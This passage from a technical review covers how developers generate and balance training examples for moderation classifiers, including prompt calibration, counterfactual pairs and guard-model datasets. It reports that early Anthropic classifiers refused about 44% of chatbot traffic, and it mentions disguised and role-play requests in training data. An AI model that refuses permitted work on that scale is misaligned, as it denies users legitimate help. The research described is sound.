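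Nakada and colleagues' experiments are encouraging, but they used tabular data rather than text. One used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. With 100 records of the rare label and 600 of the common one, the loss on the rare label was 2.19 without balancing, 1.99 with duplication and 1.89 with SMOTE. It fell to 0.77 with records written by GPT-2, a small language model. However, they had fine-tuned GPT-2 on the full training data, from which they drew the 100 rare records, so the generator had probably seen many more rare examples than the classifier was given. A forum with only 100 violating posts has no larger collection to train a generator on, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much the forum would gain.

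Lyu and colleagues propose a way to correct the bias. There are too few real violations to measure it directly, but there are plenty of real allowed posts, so the developer has the generator imitate those too. The developer then uses the difference between the average loss on real allowed posts and on imitated ones to estimate the same difference for violations, and adds that estimate to the training loss.

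This works only if the generator distorts both labels by similar amounts, which seems doubtful in moderation. Many language models refuse to write abusive text or tone it down, but readily write harmless text. Chu and colleagues used a model with its restrictions removed for this reason. If a generator wrote convincing allowed posts but toned-down violations, the estimated bias would be too small.

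### What happened when researchers balanced the labels

*MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) compared reweighting examples, copying them and generating new ones on the task of finding YouTube videos that spread myths about opioid addiction. One such myth is that only certain kinds of people are vulnerable to it. Of 1,466 videos, GPT-4o labelled 25 as supporting this myth, 180 as opposing it and 1,261 as doing neither. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on these labels and tested it on 305 videos labelled by clinical experts.

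GPT-4.1 was given the title, description, transcript and tags of a real video and asked to write a new set in a similar style. This produced 500 more supporting examples, 20 for each original, and 360 more opposing ones.

| Training method | Accuracy | Videos classified correctly | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.790 | 241 | 0.622 |
| Class weights | 0.790 | 241 | 0.603 |
| Duplicated examples | 0.748 | 228 | 0.546 |
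| Generated examples | 0.816 | 249 | 0.613 |

Generated data raised accuracy but not macro F1. The classifier got eight more videos right, but it can't have clearly improved on the rare labels, which were the reason for adding the data. Duplication did worst on both measures, as one might expect if the model memorised the 25 supporting videos.

Small differences in macro F1 mean little here, since only 16 of the expert-labelled videos supported the myth. Changing one answer on those videos could shift macro F1 by about 0.02, which is more than the gap between the scores for the original and generated data. Jung and colleagues stopped using generated data for the other seven myths because the gains were marginal and the cost high. That was reasonable, but the test can't rule out a modest benefit. It also covers only one way of generating examples. The instruction to match a real video's tone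 and style may have produced 20 variations on each of 25 videos and few new ways of supporting the myth.

Prompting a larger model, GPT-4o, was more accurate. It reached a macro F1 of 0.82 on the same myth with five labelled examples in the prompt, but running it on all 164,000 videos in the larger collection would have cost too much.

*The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (Timoneda, 2025) reports much larger gains on a different task, detecting nostalgia in party manifestos. With 50 real nostalgic sentences, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model had an F1 of 0.47 on that label. Adding 101 sentences written by GPT-4o raised the F1 to 0.85. Each prompt contained five randomly drawn examples and asked for different content, which probably produced more varied sentences than Jung and colleagues' method.

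But 0.85 is higher than the 0.82 the model reached with all 151 real sentences. Timoneda attributes the excess to overfitting, arguing that generated sentences resemble one another and are easy to recognise. This explanation makes sense only if some of the sentences used for scoring were also generated, so the gain on real sentences may be smaller than it looks.

None of these experiments separates label balance from boundary cases, but another comparison by Chu and colleagues comes closer. They took 882 safe messages that users had sent to a chatbot and had a model rewrite each into three harmful versions. Annotators kept 633 rewrites that broke the policy. They then trained two guard models on balanced sets, one without these rewrites and one with them. With the rewrites, wrong flags fell from nine to five among the 532 allowed texts, while misses rose from three to five among the 133 violating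 ones. A measure of how well the model ranked texts across all thresholds barely changed (0.952 without the rewrites, 0.950 with them). The set with the rewrites was also twice as large, so the drop in wrong flags may not be due to the boundary cases.

The clearest effect of label balance comes from a system that doesn't train on the labels. In *CaseLaw*, mentioned earlier as *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that looks up the 16 past cases most similar to a new post. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. They varied the mix of four risk levels in a library of 40,000 cases and kept everything else fixed.

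| Most common to least common label | 1:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 | 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 83.8% | 81.8% | 76.5% | 69.3% |
| Recall on the worst label | 76.6% | 71.9% | 63.7% | 51.4% |

This test varies a retrieval library, not training data, so it doesn't show that a fine-tuned model would be affected as much. In a vote among neighbours, a common label can win because more of its cases are nearby. Fine-tuning doesn't count neighbours' votes, and adjusting the decision threshold can correct part of the skew's effect. The result may be more relevant to prompted classifiers that retrieve labelled examples for each new text, since a skewed library would give them too many examples of the common label.

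Lu and colleagues also tested near-duplicates, holding the label proportions and the size of the library constant. When half of the cases had near-duplicates in the library, macro F1 fell from 83.8% to 76.3%. A library of 20,000 cases reached 78.4%, so the near-duplicates seem to have been worse than having no cases in their place. Copies probably do more damage in a vote than in training, because they can take up several of the 16 votes. But a developer who fills a library with synthetic cases would have the same problem if the generator kept producing the same few violations in slightly different words.

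## How does a model write hard cases against the current classifier, and does it help?

In 2024 Levi and colleagues published Intent-based Prompt Calibration (IPC), a method that addresses both label imbalance and missing boundary cases. A language model writes roughly equal numbers of examples for each label, targeting the mistakes of the classifier under development. That classifier is prompt-based, so the developer uses the examples to find faults in the prompt and to score revised versions. The method produces a revised prompt and a small labelled set of hard cases.

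### How the loop works

The developer writes a short description of the task and a first prompt, and can add some real examples. A language model receives the description and the prompt, with instructions to write a batch of varied examples that the prompt would get wrong, with the same number for each label. The model hasn't yet seen the classifier make any mistakes, so it can only guess the weak points from the prompt's wording.

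An annotator, who can be a person or another model, then labels the batch. The annotator may disagree with the intended label, most often on boundary cases, so the labels are only approximately balanced.

The classifier judges the same examples using the current prompt. A model called the analyser gets the classifier's accuracy, a confusion matrix and a set of its mistakes, and summarises the main kinds of failure in fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Another model call uses this summary, along with recent prompts and their scores, to write a new prompt that has to follow the analysis and differ from the earlier prompts.

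From the second round on, the generator receives earlier prompts, examples misclassified under those prompts, and a few realistic examples as seeds. It is instructed to keep the seeds' style and length and to target either the same weaknesses or new ones. The system removes examples that mean nearly the same thing as others. The loop stops when the score hasn't improved for several rounds or the budget runs out.

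Levi and colleagues released their code as *AutoPrompt*, and say a run with GPT-4 Turbo typically costs under $1. According to the documentation, accuracy may fluctuate during a run. One likely reason is that the set of examples keeps growing, so a prompt that scores 70% on 40 hard examples may be better than one that scored 80% on the first ten. The documentation therefore recommends continuing to revise the prompt after the set is complete. In a 30-round run that adds ten examples a round up to a limit of 50, the first five rounds build the set and the other 25 only refine the prompt.

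Fifty examples are still few. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% would score between about 69% and 91% on most random sets of that size, so when 30 prompts are compared, part of the best prompt's lead is probably luck. The final prompt needs a test on examples not used to choose it. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), developers improve a classifier only by editing its policy text, then freeze the text and test it once on hidden data. IPC's published results also come from separate test reviews.

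### One round on spoilers

Suppose a film site wants to block reviews that contain spoilers. Its first prompt simply asks whether a review contains one, as the first prompt in IPC's spoiler experiment did. The site's moderators count hints about a character's fate as spoilers, but they let reviewers mention that a film has a twist. Neither rule is in the prompt. The generator might write these four reviews:

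| Generated review | Moderators' label | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't get too attached to the lighthouse keeper." | Spoiler | No spoiler |
| "Once Ruth reads the letter, her marriage is finished." | Spoiler | Spoiler |
| "There's a twist near the end, and I gasped." | No spoiler | Spoiler |
| "The storm is so loud that I spilled my popcorn." | No spoiler | No spoiler |

The classifier gets two of the four right, misses one spoiler and wrongly flags one review. The analyser might report that the prompt doesn't cover hints about what happens to characters and leads the classifier to treat any mention of a twist as a spoiler. The next prompt would then tell the classifier to flag a review if a reader could work out a character's fate from it, and to pass one that mentions a twist without describing it.

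In the second round, the generator sees the mistakes and some real reviews. Real reviews are often long and rambling, so the generator might hide the next hint in a paragraph about the lead actor's career, ending with regret that he can't be in the sequel. If the classifier passes that review, the next revision could add that news about the cast can reveal a death.

The site chose its own rule about twists, and another site might ban even mentioning one. The first prompt doesn't contain enough information for any model to infer which rule the moderators want, but a labelled boundary case does.

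### The experiments on film reviews

Levi and colleagues compared IPC with two earlier methods on the three IMDB tasks: spoilers, parental guidance and sentiment. OPRO shows a model earlier prompts and their scores and asks it for a better prompt. PE gives more detailed instructions to the model that rewrites prompts. All three methods ran for 50 rounds. OPRO and PE used real reviews, while IPC used synthetic reviews, with ten real ones as seeds.

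GPT-4 Turbo supplied the correct labels, following a long prompt whose specific preferences stood in for a user's wishes. The parental-guidance version, for instance, counted remarks on an actor's attractiveness as adult content. Each task's test set had 250 real reviews per label. IPC was more accurate than OPRO and PE on all three tasks, and its results varied less, especially with few training examples.

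OPRO's final spoiler prompt did little more than reword the original question. PE's included turning points and the resolution of conflicts, which covered part of the labelling prompt. IPC's also covered suggestive or emotional language that gives away the plot indirectly, and it listed things to allow, such as comments on acting and direction.

For spoilers and parental guidance, the generated reviews were close to an even split between labels, unlike the mostly "No" real ones.

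The gap between the methods was wider on the 300 synthetic reviews that the researchers added for the sentiment task. This is partly because the labelling prompt counted a review as favourable unless the reviewer explicitly expressed dissatisfaction, so even a flat plot summary was favourable. The IMDB dataset leaves out middling reviews, so OPRO and PE had few examples from which to learn this rule. IPC could generate such examples and get labels for them.

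That is an advantage if the classifier will have to handle lukewarm reviews in use. But the 300 test reviews came from a generator similar to the one that wrote IPC's training examples. IPC may have learned to handle the kind of hard reviews that generator produces, which may differ from the hard reviews people write.

Levi and colleagues also applied IPC to prompts for writing reviews. They first calibrated a prompt that rates reviews from 1 to 5 for enthusiasm and reliability, then used its ratings to improve the writing prompt. Hardly any real reviews earned a 5, so the generator corrected this skew by writing more examples near the top of the scale. Reviews from the original writing prompt averaged 4.40. IPC raised the average to 4.80, while reviews from OPRO's prompts averaged 4.31 and those from PE's averaged 4.09.

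### Which part of the system helped?

The researchers then removed parts of IPC one at a time and repeated the spoiler task with 50 training examples. The table shows the percentage accuracy and the spread of the results.

| Version | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4 ± 1.7 | 72.6 ± 3.8 |
| Without iterative generation | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 67.0 ± 4.1 |
| Without synthetic data | 83.3 ± 2.4 | 62.6 ± 4.1 |
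| Without error analysis | 77.8 ± 2.2 | 64.3 ± 3.8 |

Synthetic data raised accuracy by 5.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo, or about 26 of the 500 test reviews, and by 10 points with GPT-3.5. Very little of the GPT-4 Turbo gain came from aiming new examples at past failures, since accuracy fell by only 1.1 points without iterative generation, less than the spread. With GPT-3.5 it fell by 5.6 points, so a weaker classifier may benefit more from examples aimed at its mistakes.

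Error analysis mattered more than synthetic data with GPT-4 Turbo. The version that analysed errors on real reviews reached 83.3%, compared with 77.8% for the version with synthetic reviews but no error analysis. Levi and colleagues note that this contradicts OPRO's developers, who had found no benefit from showing the model its errors. *ESPO* (2026) supports Levi and colleagues. When several methods started from deliberately poor prompts, only those that used error analysis recovered a usable prompt. Adding worked examples to the poor prompt slightly lowered average accuracy, from 31.12% to 29.65%, while ESPO's error-based method raised it to 74.67%.

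The ablation removed balanced labels and hard cases together, so it doesn't show which of the two made the synthetic data helpful. Balance alone could have a large effect, because IPC chooses prompts by accuracy, which on skewed data can favour a prompt that never detects a spoiler over a more useful one.

A balanced training set of real reviews would have distinguished between the two explanations. The researchers had already collected 250 real reviews with each label for testing, so finding 25 more of each for training would have been easy. If IPC had done as well with those as with synthetic reviews, the difficulty of the synthetic ones would have added nothing. Choosing prompts by macro F1 would have been an even easier check, since a prompt that never finds a spoiler gets a low macro F1 even when the labels are skewed.

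The evidence that synthetic data makes results more stable is weaker still. Removing it widened the spread from 1.7 to 2.4 points with GPT-4 Turbo and from 3.8 to 4.1 with GPT-3.5. With five runs of each version, a standard test would detect a difference only if one spread were about two and a half times the other, and the larger ratio here is 1.4. Sensitivity to wording also makes any single result unreliable. The *AutoPrompt* documentation gives two spoiler prompts with nearly the same meaning that score 81 and 72 with GPT-4, a bigger gap than the one synthetic data made.

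The labels also limit the conclusions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy of 88.4% means that it gave the same answer under IPC's prompt and the labelling prompt on about 442 of 500 reviews. This is a reasonable test of whether IPC can recover rules that its first prompt left out, but not of whether moderators would agree with the verdicts. The labelling prompts also read as if a model had written them. The spoiler prompt opens with "To improve the IMDB review spoiler classifier", which sounds like a revision of an earlier prompt. If a model did write them, their rules may have been easier for IPC to match than rules a person would write.

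### Tests with later models

IPC's exact figures are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are long superseded. Researchers still generate examples while revising a prompt, however. *Promptomatix* (2025), for example, builds synthetic training data from a description of the task. Several later studies help answer questions that IPC's ablation left open, although none tests a moderation classifier.

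Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, come closest to a repeat of IPC. Their system, Forge, had GPT-5.5 revise prompts for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They tested it on eight tasks, including classifying financial terms and answering questions from several documents. They added its parts one at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 55.66 |
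| Revised prompts, real examples only | 64.17 |
| Plus synthetic examples based on random real ones | 62.38 |
| Plus a record of failures to guide generation | 68.24 |
| Plus four kinds of variation on each failure | 72.18 |

In Forge, untargeted synthetic examples made the prompts slightly worse, while targeted ones made them much better. This may only look like stronger evidence for targeting the classifier's mistakes than IPC's 1.1-point gain, because the two baselines differ. Even without iteration, IPC's generator had instructions to write hard examples with balanced labels, whereas Forge's untargeted examples were just new versions of random ones.

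Forge also has a model describe the underlying fault before generating new tasks, because a generator given a single failed example tends to reword it. In one task, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, and it missed one because it had read only the first page of results. In another, the same fault led it to accept only two of ten payment requests. Forge recorded both failures under one fault and could then generate tasks about long lists in other settings.

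Each fault leads to four kinds of new example. Some repeat the fault in a new setting, some present a case where the correction would be wrong, some change one condition so that the right answer changes, and some add distractions. For instance, a program answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had the actor's full name, "Michael Andrew Fox". A new question kept the same clues but asked for the name he uses professionally, which made the original answer correct. A prompt revised to always require full names would fail this question.

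That question is a boundary case in the sense used here, but Yuan and Qian added all four kinds together, so their gain of 3.94 points can't be credited to boundary cases alone. They also tried Forge's examples with three other prompt-revision methods on three tasks, and all nine scores rose, by 2 to 9 points. Fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning on the enlarged sets gave scores 4 to 8 points higher than fine-tuning it on the original data. So examples written against a prompt can also be useful for training weights, at least on these tasks. Some of the improvement may come from having more examples, though, and Yuan and Qian say future work should separate the effect of size from that of selection.

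*SIPDO* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) varies difficulty without balancing the labels. Its generator draws labels in the same proportions as the real data and writes a question to fit each one. The questions get harder in steps, usually ten, and the revised prompt has to pass the current question and all the earlier ones before the next step begins. On six reasoning tasks, GPT-4o averaged 89.1% with the resulting prompts. Without the steps in difficulty, it averaged 73.7%, below the 81.5% it reached when told to reason step by step.

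This suggests that difficulty can matter when label balance stays the same, but it doesn't show that boundary cases matter. The generator's instructions were to avoid ambiguity, so its hard questions needed more reasoning but still had clear answers. Synthetic data also weren't essential to strong results. PromptAgent, which searches for better prompts using existing data, averaged 89.2% with GPT-4o, although SIPDO did better with GPT-4o-mini (87.3% to 85.2%).

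Asking for hard examples isn't enough to get them. When Yu and colleagues replaced the gradual steps with a request for the most unusual examples possible, accuracy didn't improve. The model solved some of these examples at once, and others were slight alterations of existing ones. IPC's first round relies on a similar request, so a developer should check how many of the generated examples the classifier gets wrong.

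A developer with a large real data set may be able to find hard examples instead of writing them. *C-MOP* (2026) looks for pairs of similar examples where the model got one right and the other wrong, then asks a model what rule is missing from the prompt. *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025) picks representative examples and adds the pairs furthest apart in meaning, which it calls boundary cases. But those pairs lie at the edges of the collection and may be far from the boundary between labels. Neither method can find examples that the collection lacks, such as the lukewarm reviews missing from IMDB.

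### When hard cases make a prompt worse

Too much attention to hard cases can make a prompt worse on easy ones. In an example from *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the starting prompt had an accuracy of 74.1%. Revising it after a question the model had got wrong raised accuracy to 88.9%, while revising it after one the model had got right lowered accuracy to 38.5%. But repeated revisions kept adding special instructions, and after 12 steps the prompt was more than 1,000 tokens long and its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%, slightly below where it began.

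Their remedy is to test each new prompt on easy questions too. They keep a pool of questions that the starting prompt answered correctly and draw 20 of them in every round. They accept a new prompt only if

improvement on hard questions − λ × loss on easy questions > 0

λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round, so the penalty for breaking easy questions grows. Suppose a new prompt in the first round fixes 30% of the hard questions but breaks 3 of the 20 easy ones. The result is 0.30 − 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, and the prompt passes. If it broke a fourth easy question, the result would be zero and the old prompt would stay. In one example, a prompt tuned this way reached 95.1% with only about 300 tokens.

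IPC has no separate check on easy cases, though its good results on ordinary IMDB reviews suggest that its prompts didn't become too specialised. A prompt that looks for subtle hints may also flag some harmless reviews, and the tests could understate this problem because they had equal numbers of reviews with and without spoilers. Where spoilers are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most flags wrong.

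Hard cases don't always lead to long prompts. In *EDGEGEN*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) tuned the instructions and supporting code of an airline's customer-service agent on either ten human-written scenarios or ten synthetic ones, which included requests that the airline's policy forbids. With Gemma-4-e4b, a small model, the human-written scenarios led to a prompt that spelled out the cancellation rules, while the synthetic ones led to a general instruction to check all the policy's requirements before changing a booking.

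Abichandani and colleagues tested both versions on ten other scenarios written by people, measuring how far the agent got with each task on average.

| Tuned on | Gemma-4-e4b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original version) | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Human-written scenarios | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic scenarios | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Each kind of scenario improved on the original, but the differences between them are too small to rank them with only ten test scenarios. Better scores on synthetic validation scenarios didn't consistently carry over to human-written ones, so they are weak evidence of progress on real cases.

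Harder training data didn't always help either. In a separate experiment, Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on equal amounts of data with different numbers of rule violations per request. Its best-case progress score rose from 0.35 to 0.67 with one violation, but was 0.24 with two and 0.38 with three. The test was small and the results come from fine-tuning, so they may not hold for prompts.

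### Putting people back in the loop

In IPC's experiments, a fixed prompt stood in for the user and labelled the synthetic training reviews by the same rules as the test reviews. A person might not apply those rules as consistently to borderline texts. IPC instructs the analyser to treat the labels as certainly correct, and the model that writes the next prompt to follow the analysis even if it seems to contradict the task. One careless label in a batch of ten could therefore become a rule in the next prompt. In later work on fine-tuning, Mazza and Levi gave the generator a target label and had models debate whether the text fitted it.

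The *AutoPrompt* documentation recommends starting with a human annotator. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, designed a system around one because they argue that automatic methods often miss intentions that people haven't put into words. Their system generates inputs that are likely to be ambiguous under the current prompt. When the model responds badly, the user marks the response and briefly explains what is wrong. The system then writes a few similar cases for the user to label, which tests whether the explanation holds beyond the first example. Every labelled case stays in the test set, so the user can see whether a later revision undoes an earlier fix.

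In a study with 16 participants, people using this system wrote more specific prompts and built larger test sets than people using a simpler tool. The model's behaviour also matched their intentions better. The study was small and concerned prompts for generating text, so it is little evidence of how accurate a moderation classifier would become. Lee and Kahng also cite research on "criteria drift", in which people's standards change as they see a model's outputs. A moderator who labels hints as harmless in the first round of IPC might call them spoilers by the tenth, and the early labels would then need correcting before they could be used to score another prompt.

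## How can a written policy be turned into matched violating and allowed examples?

A developer can generate examples from a written policy before there is any classifier to attack. For each prohibition in the policy, a language model can write one text that violates it and a similar one that doesn't. This is useful for a new policy with no labelled data, and the examples don't go out of date when the developer fixes one classifier's faults. But they aren't guaranteed to be hard for the classifier to label correctly.

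### Flipping the label with a small edit

People wrote matched examples by hand before language models could do so reliably. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDB reviews while changing as little as possible. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

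The researchers trained classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both, and tested them on new reviews of each kind. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a support vector machine, which adds up weights for individual words, and BERT, a small language model.

| Training reviews | Word weights, originals | Word weights, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
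| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The word-weighing classifier trained on original reviews did about as well as guessing on revised ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with favourable reviews and "horror" with unfavourable ones. A worker who turns an unfavourable review of a horror film into a favourable one leaves "horror" in place, so in the combined data the word is about equally common under both labels and no longer predicts either.

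This follows from the training rule described earlier, in which each example pushes with a force equal to the gap between its score and its label. Suppose a violating text and its allowed twin both contain "dose" and score 0.8. The violating text pushes the weight of "dose" up by 0.2 and the allowed one down by 0.8, so the weight falls. The two pushes balance when both texts score 0.5. After that, only the words that differ between the twins can separate them.

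To remove a word's correlation with the label completely, both violating and allowed texts need twins, which are edited copies with the opposite label. Suppose "dose" appears in 90 of 100 violating texts and 10 of 100 allowed ones, and the edits leave it in place. If every text gets a twin, the word appears in 100 of 200 texts under each label. If only the violating texts get twins, it appears in 90 of 100 violating texts and 100 of 200 allowed ones, so it is still 1.8 times as common among violations, down from nine times.

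BERT had relied less on such words, but it also became more accurate. Adding 1,700 revisions raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 95.1%, while adding 1,700 more originals raised it only to 86.1%. On original reviews, however, BERT scored 1.7 points lower with the revisions than with the extra originals. The same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions, so results on other sites are better evidence that the classifier learned something general. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% with the mixed data and 80.0% with the same number of originals.

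*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses small edits for testing instead of training. It defines the local decision boundary around a test example *x* as all texts within some distance ε of *x*, together with their correct labels. A contrast set is a sample of those texts, usually ones whose label differs from that of *x*. In practice, experts decide what counts as a small change. A classifier is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly.

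Consistency, the share of matched pairs in which both examples are classified correctly, is a much stricter measure than accuracy. A classifier that relies only on the words a pair shares assigns both examples the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right and scores 50% on accuracy but zero on consistency. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing benchmarks and found that performance dropped by up to 25% on them.

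They kept classifiers out of the process because examples chosen to fool one model reflect that model's quirks. They also doubted that the edits could be automated, since a program that can change a text's correct label must usually be able to do the classification task already. That objection was strong in 2020, but large language models can now often do the task, and the developer wants to train a smaller model that does it more cheaply.

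A looser edit may be more useful than the smallest possible one. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They generated looser revisions of reviews, which resembled the originals but used more varied language. In some settings, these revisions improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-made ones did.

### Covering a policy with a grid

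A developer with a new policy may have hardly any texts to edit. *ShieldGemma* (2024), a paper on a family of guard models, describes how Google's developers generated texts from combinations of attributes. They chose four types of harm: hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. A language model then listed topics and subtopics for these, along with uses such as emails and tweets. A model wrote a user's message for each combination. For example, the combination of hate speech, chefs, stereotypes, a report and the UK produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are.

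This gave 50,000 user messages and 50,000 exchanges that included a chatbot's reply, spread evenly over the grid. The developers generated 20,000 more by asking for greater variety or difficulty, and added 14,000 from an existing collection. The total of 134,000 was too many for people to label, so the developers cut it to 15,000. They grouped similar texts, then drew from each group, mostly picking texts that an earlier model had given a probability near 0.5 of being violations.

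A grid spreads examples across topics, but it doesn't determine whether each one violates the policy. The request about chefs shows this, because Google's hate-speech rule protects attributes such as race, religion and disability, and being a chef isn't one of them. Human raters therefore set the final labels. They labeled 2,671 of the 4,500 test examples (59%) benign, although some of those were meant to be benign.

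Google's developers also made matched texts by having a model swap one identity term, such as a nationality, for another while keeping the original label. These pairs teach a classifier to ignore the swap, unlike the pairs in this section, which teach it that an edit should reverse the verdict.

### Writing down what is allowed

A policy that lists only forbidden content gives a generator little guidance on how to write allowed examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote rules for both forbidden and permitted content and called them a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining school chemistry.

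Some of the permitted entries look like hard negatives because they reuse words from the forbidden rules. They include purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, developing release systems for a computer program and "increasing concentration when working". The permitted list also contains crimes such as counterfeiting money, presumably because this classifier only has to detect chemical-weapons content.

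A model without safety training writes questions for every category, then both harmful and harmless replies to each question. The replies to one question are roughly matched because they share a topic but differ in label. Another model removes refusals, which would otherwise enter the data as examples of harmful content. The developers then paraphrase and translate the examples to produce more of them, add disguised requests, and mix in ordinary harmless texts from outside contractors.

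The first classifiers that Anthropic built this way were far too cautious, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chatbot service. An improved version for the same constitution refused about 1.74%. The developers had greatly expanded the list of permitted content, but they had also reset the thresholds and expanded the paraphrasing and other rewriting, so the drop can't be credited to the permitted rules alone. Sharma and colleagues say, however, that such rules are essential for limiting needless refusals.

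A separate classifier for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry, so the overall increase can be small even if the classifier makes many mistakes on hard negatives.

The 2026 successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), flags only 0.05% of production traffic. But its classifiers were trained on synthetic data made by the 2025 method, and the reported improvements are mostly in the system's design. For example, the new classifier reads each reply together with the question, and a first check that uses little compute passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The lower rate is therefore a good result for the whole system but little evidence about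 how to write training examples.

### HaloGuard's pairs

Anthropic's permitted list consists mostly of broad topics and doesn't match particular allowed texts to particular violations. *HaloGuard 1.0* extends the method by giving every harmful subcategory its own harmless counterpart. Its constitution has 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Of the policies, 29 cover harmful subjects such as fraud and violence, and 17 cover ordinary ones such as programming and daily life.

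The entry for a harmful subcategory contains a description, a list of words it shares with innocent texts, and a list of innocent uses that a classifier might confuse with it. For instance, the entry on choosing a fuel for arson lists "accelerant" and "pour pattern" as shared words, and innocent uses such as analysing a fire investigator's report and lighting a campfire. These lists give the generator a topic for the matching harmless example and the words to keep in it.

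To make the texts sound like real messages, the generator also receives a seed from an existing collection. It writes both members of the pair in one call, so they have the same tone and a similar length. If all the violating texts were real and all the allowed ones synthetic, a classifier could get the labels right by detecting which texts were synthetic. Even careful edits can be detected. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time.

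Suppose a subcategory of the fraud policy covers tricking people into paying rent to the wrong person. The shared words might be "tenants", "landlord" and "bank details", and the most confusable innocent use is a warning about the same trick. With a casual real message as the seed, the generator might write the first two of these requests:

| Request to a chatbot | Label |
|---|---|
| "can you write a note to the tenants at 12 Mill Road saying the landlord's bank details have changed? I'm not the landlord but they won't check" | Violating |
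| "can you write a note to the tenants at 12 Mill Road about fake messages saying the landlord's bank details have changed?" | Allowed |
| "can you write a fraud warning to the tenants at 12 Mill Road saying the landlord's account isn't safe and to pay me until he notices?" | Violating |

Neither of the first two requests contains an alarming word. They share an address, a topic and a tone, so a classifier can't separate them by any of these. But a matched pair may introduce a new shortcut. Here, the classifier could learn that "fake messages" or "warning" makes a request safe, and it would then allow the third request.

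HaloGuard's pairs could have this problem because the harmless text in each pair takes one of nine approved angles, such as legal, historical, journalistic or detection and enforcement. If those angles appeared only in allowed texts, a classifier would learn to treat words like "statute" or "historian" as signs that a text is allowed. To prevent this, the developers bar the generator from presenting a harmful request as harmless just because it has a fictional or historical setting. They also apply any disguise, such as role play or unusual formatting, to both harmful and harmless texts.

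The one policy that *HaloGuard 1.0* prints in detail suggests that the balance may still be imperfect. Its arson entry allows three ways of asking, three levels of detail and three formats, for 27 combinations. The entry on business idioms such as "crush the competition" allows only direct requests for an overview, in two formats. Without harmless role play and step-by-step requests from elsewhere in the data, the form of a request would be a clue to its label. One of the ordinary harmless policies covers innocent role play, but the report doesn't give the proportions.

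The developers also attached four to six real statutes, court cases, datasets or similar references to each harmless twin. A search for errors found that about 3% of these citations were wrong. The build stops if any subcategory has no twin, so every subcategory is covered, which is rarely true of hand-picked hard negatives.

### Two kinds of false positive

The finished data set has 1,259,451 records in three groups.

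| Group | Records | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | Teach the classifier what to flag |
| Harmless-boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% | Prevent false positives close to a policy's line |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% | Prevent false positives on everyday requests |

A boundary false positive is a wrong flag on a text that resembles a violation, such as a fire investigator's question about accelerants. Adding unrelated texts, such as recipes and holiday plans, to the training data would do little to prevent this error. A baseline false positive is a wrong flag, perhaps triggered by rudeness or odd formatting, on a text that isn't close to violating any policy. Adding harmless texts about arson and fraud may not prevent this second error, and a classifier trained on little else may learn to flag anything unfamiliar.

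HaloGuard's developers put each pair and all its disguised or translated versions in the same split (training, evaluation or testing). An ordinary search for duplicates would not keep a pair together, because its two members are different strings. If one were used for training and the other for testing, the test would partly measure how the classifier treats a topic it had already seen. About 97% of the records are for training.

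### The remark about the weather

If a feature appears in only the violating or only the allowed examples, a classifier can learn to predict the label from that feature. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated the harmful examples into other languages but not the harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

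They then translated both members of each pair into 46 languages. They had to check the translations separately because translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. In one case, the model refused in Swahili and a filter that looked for English refusals missed it, so the refusal entered the data as a harmless example.

Translating both sides helped, but *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the fix only partial. The smaller of its two models, with 0.8 billion parameters, had these false-positive rates in a multilingual test:

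| Language group | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
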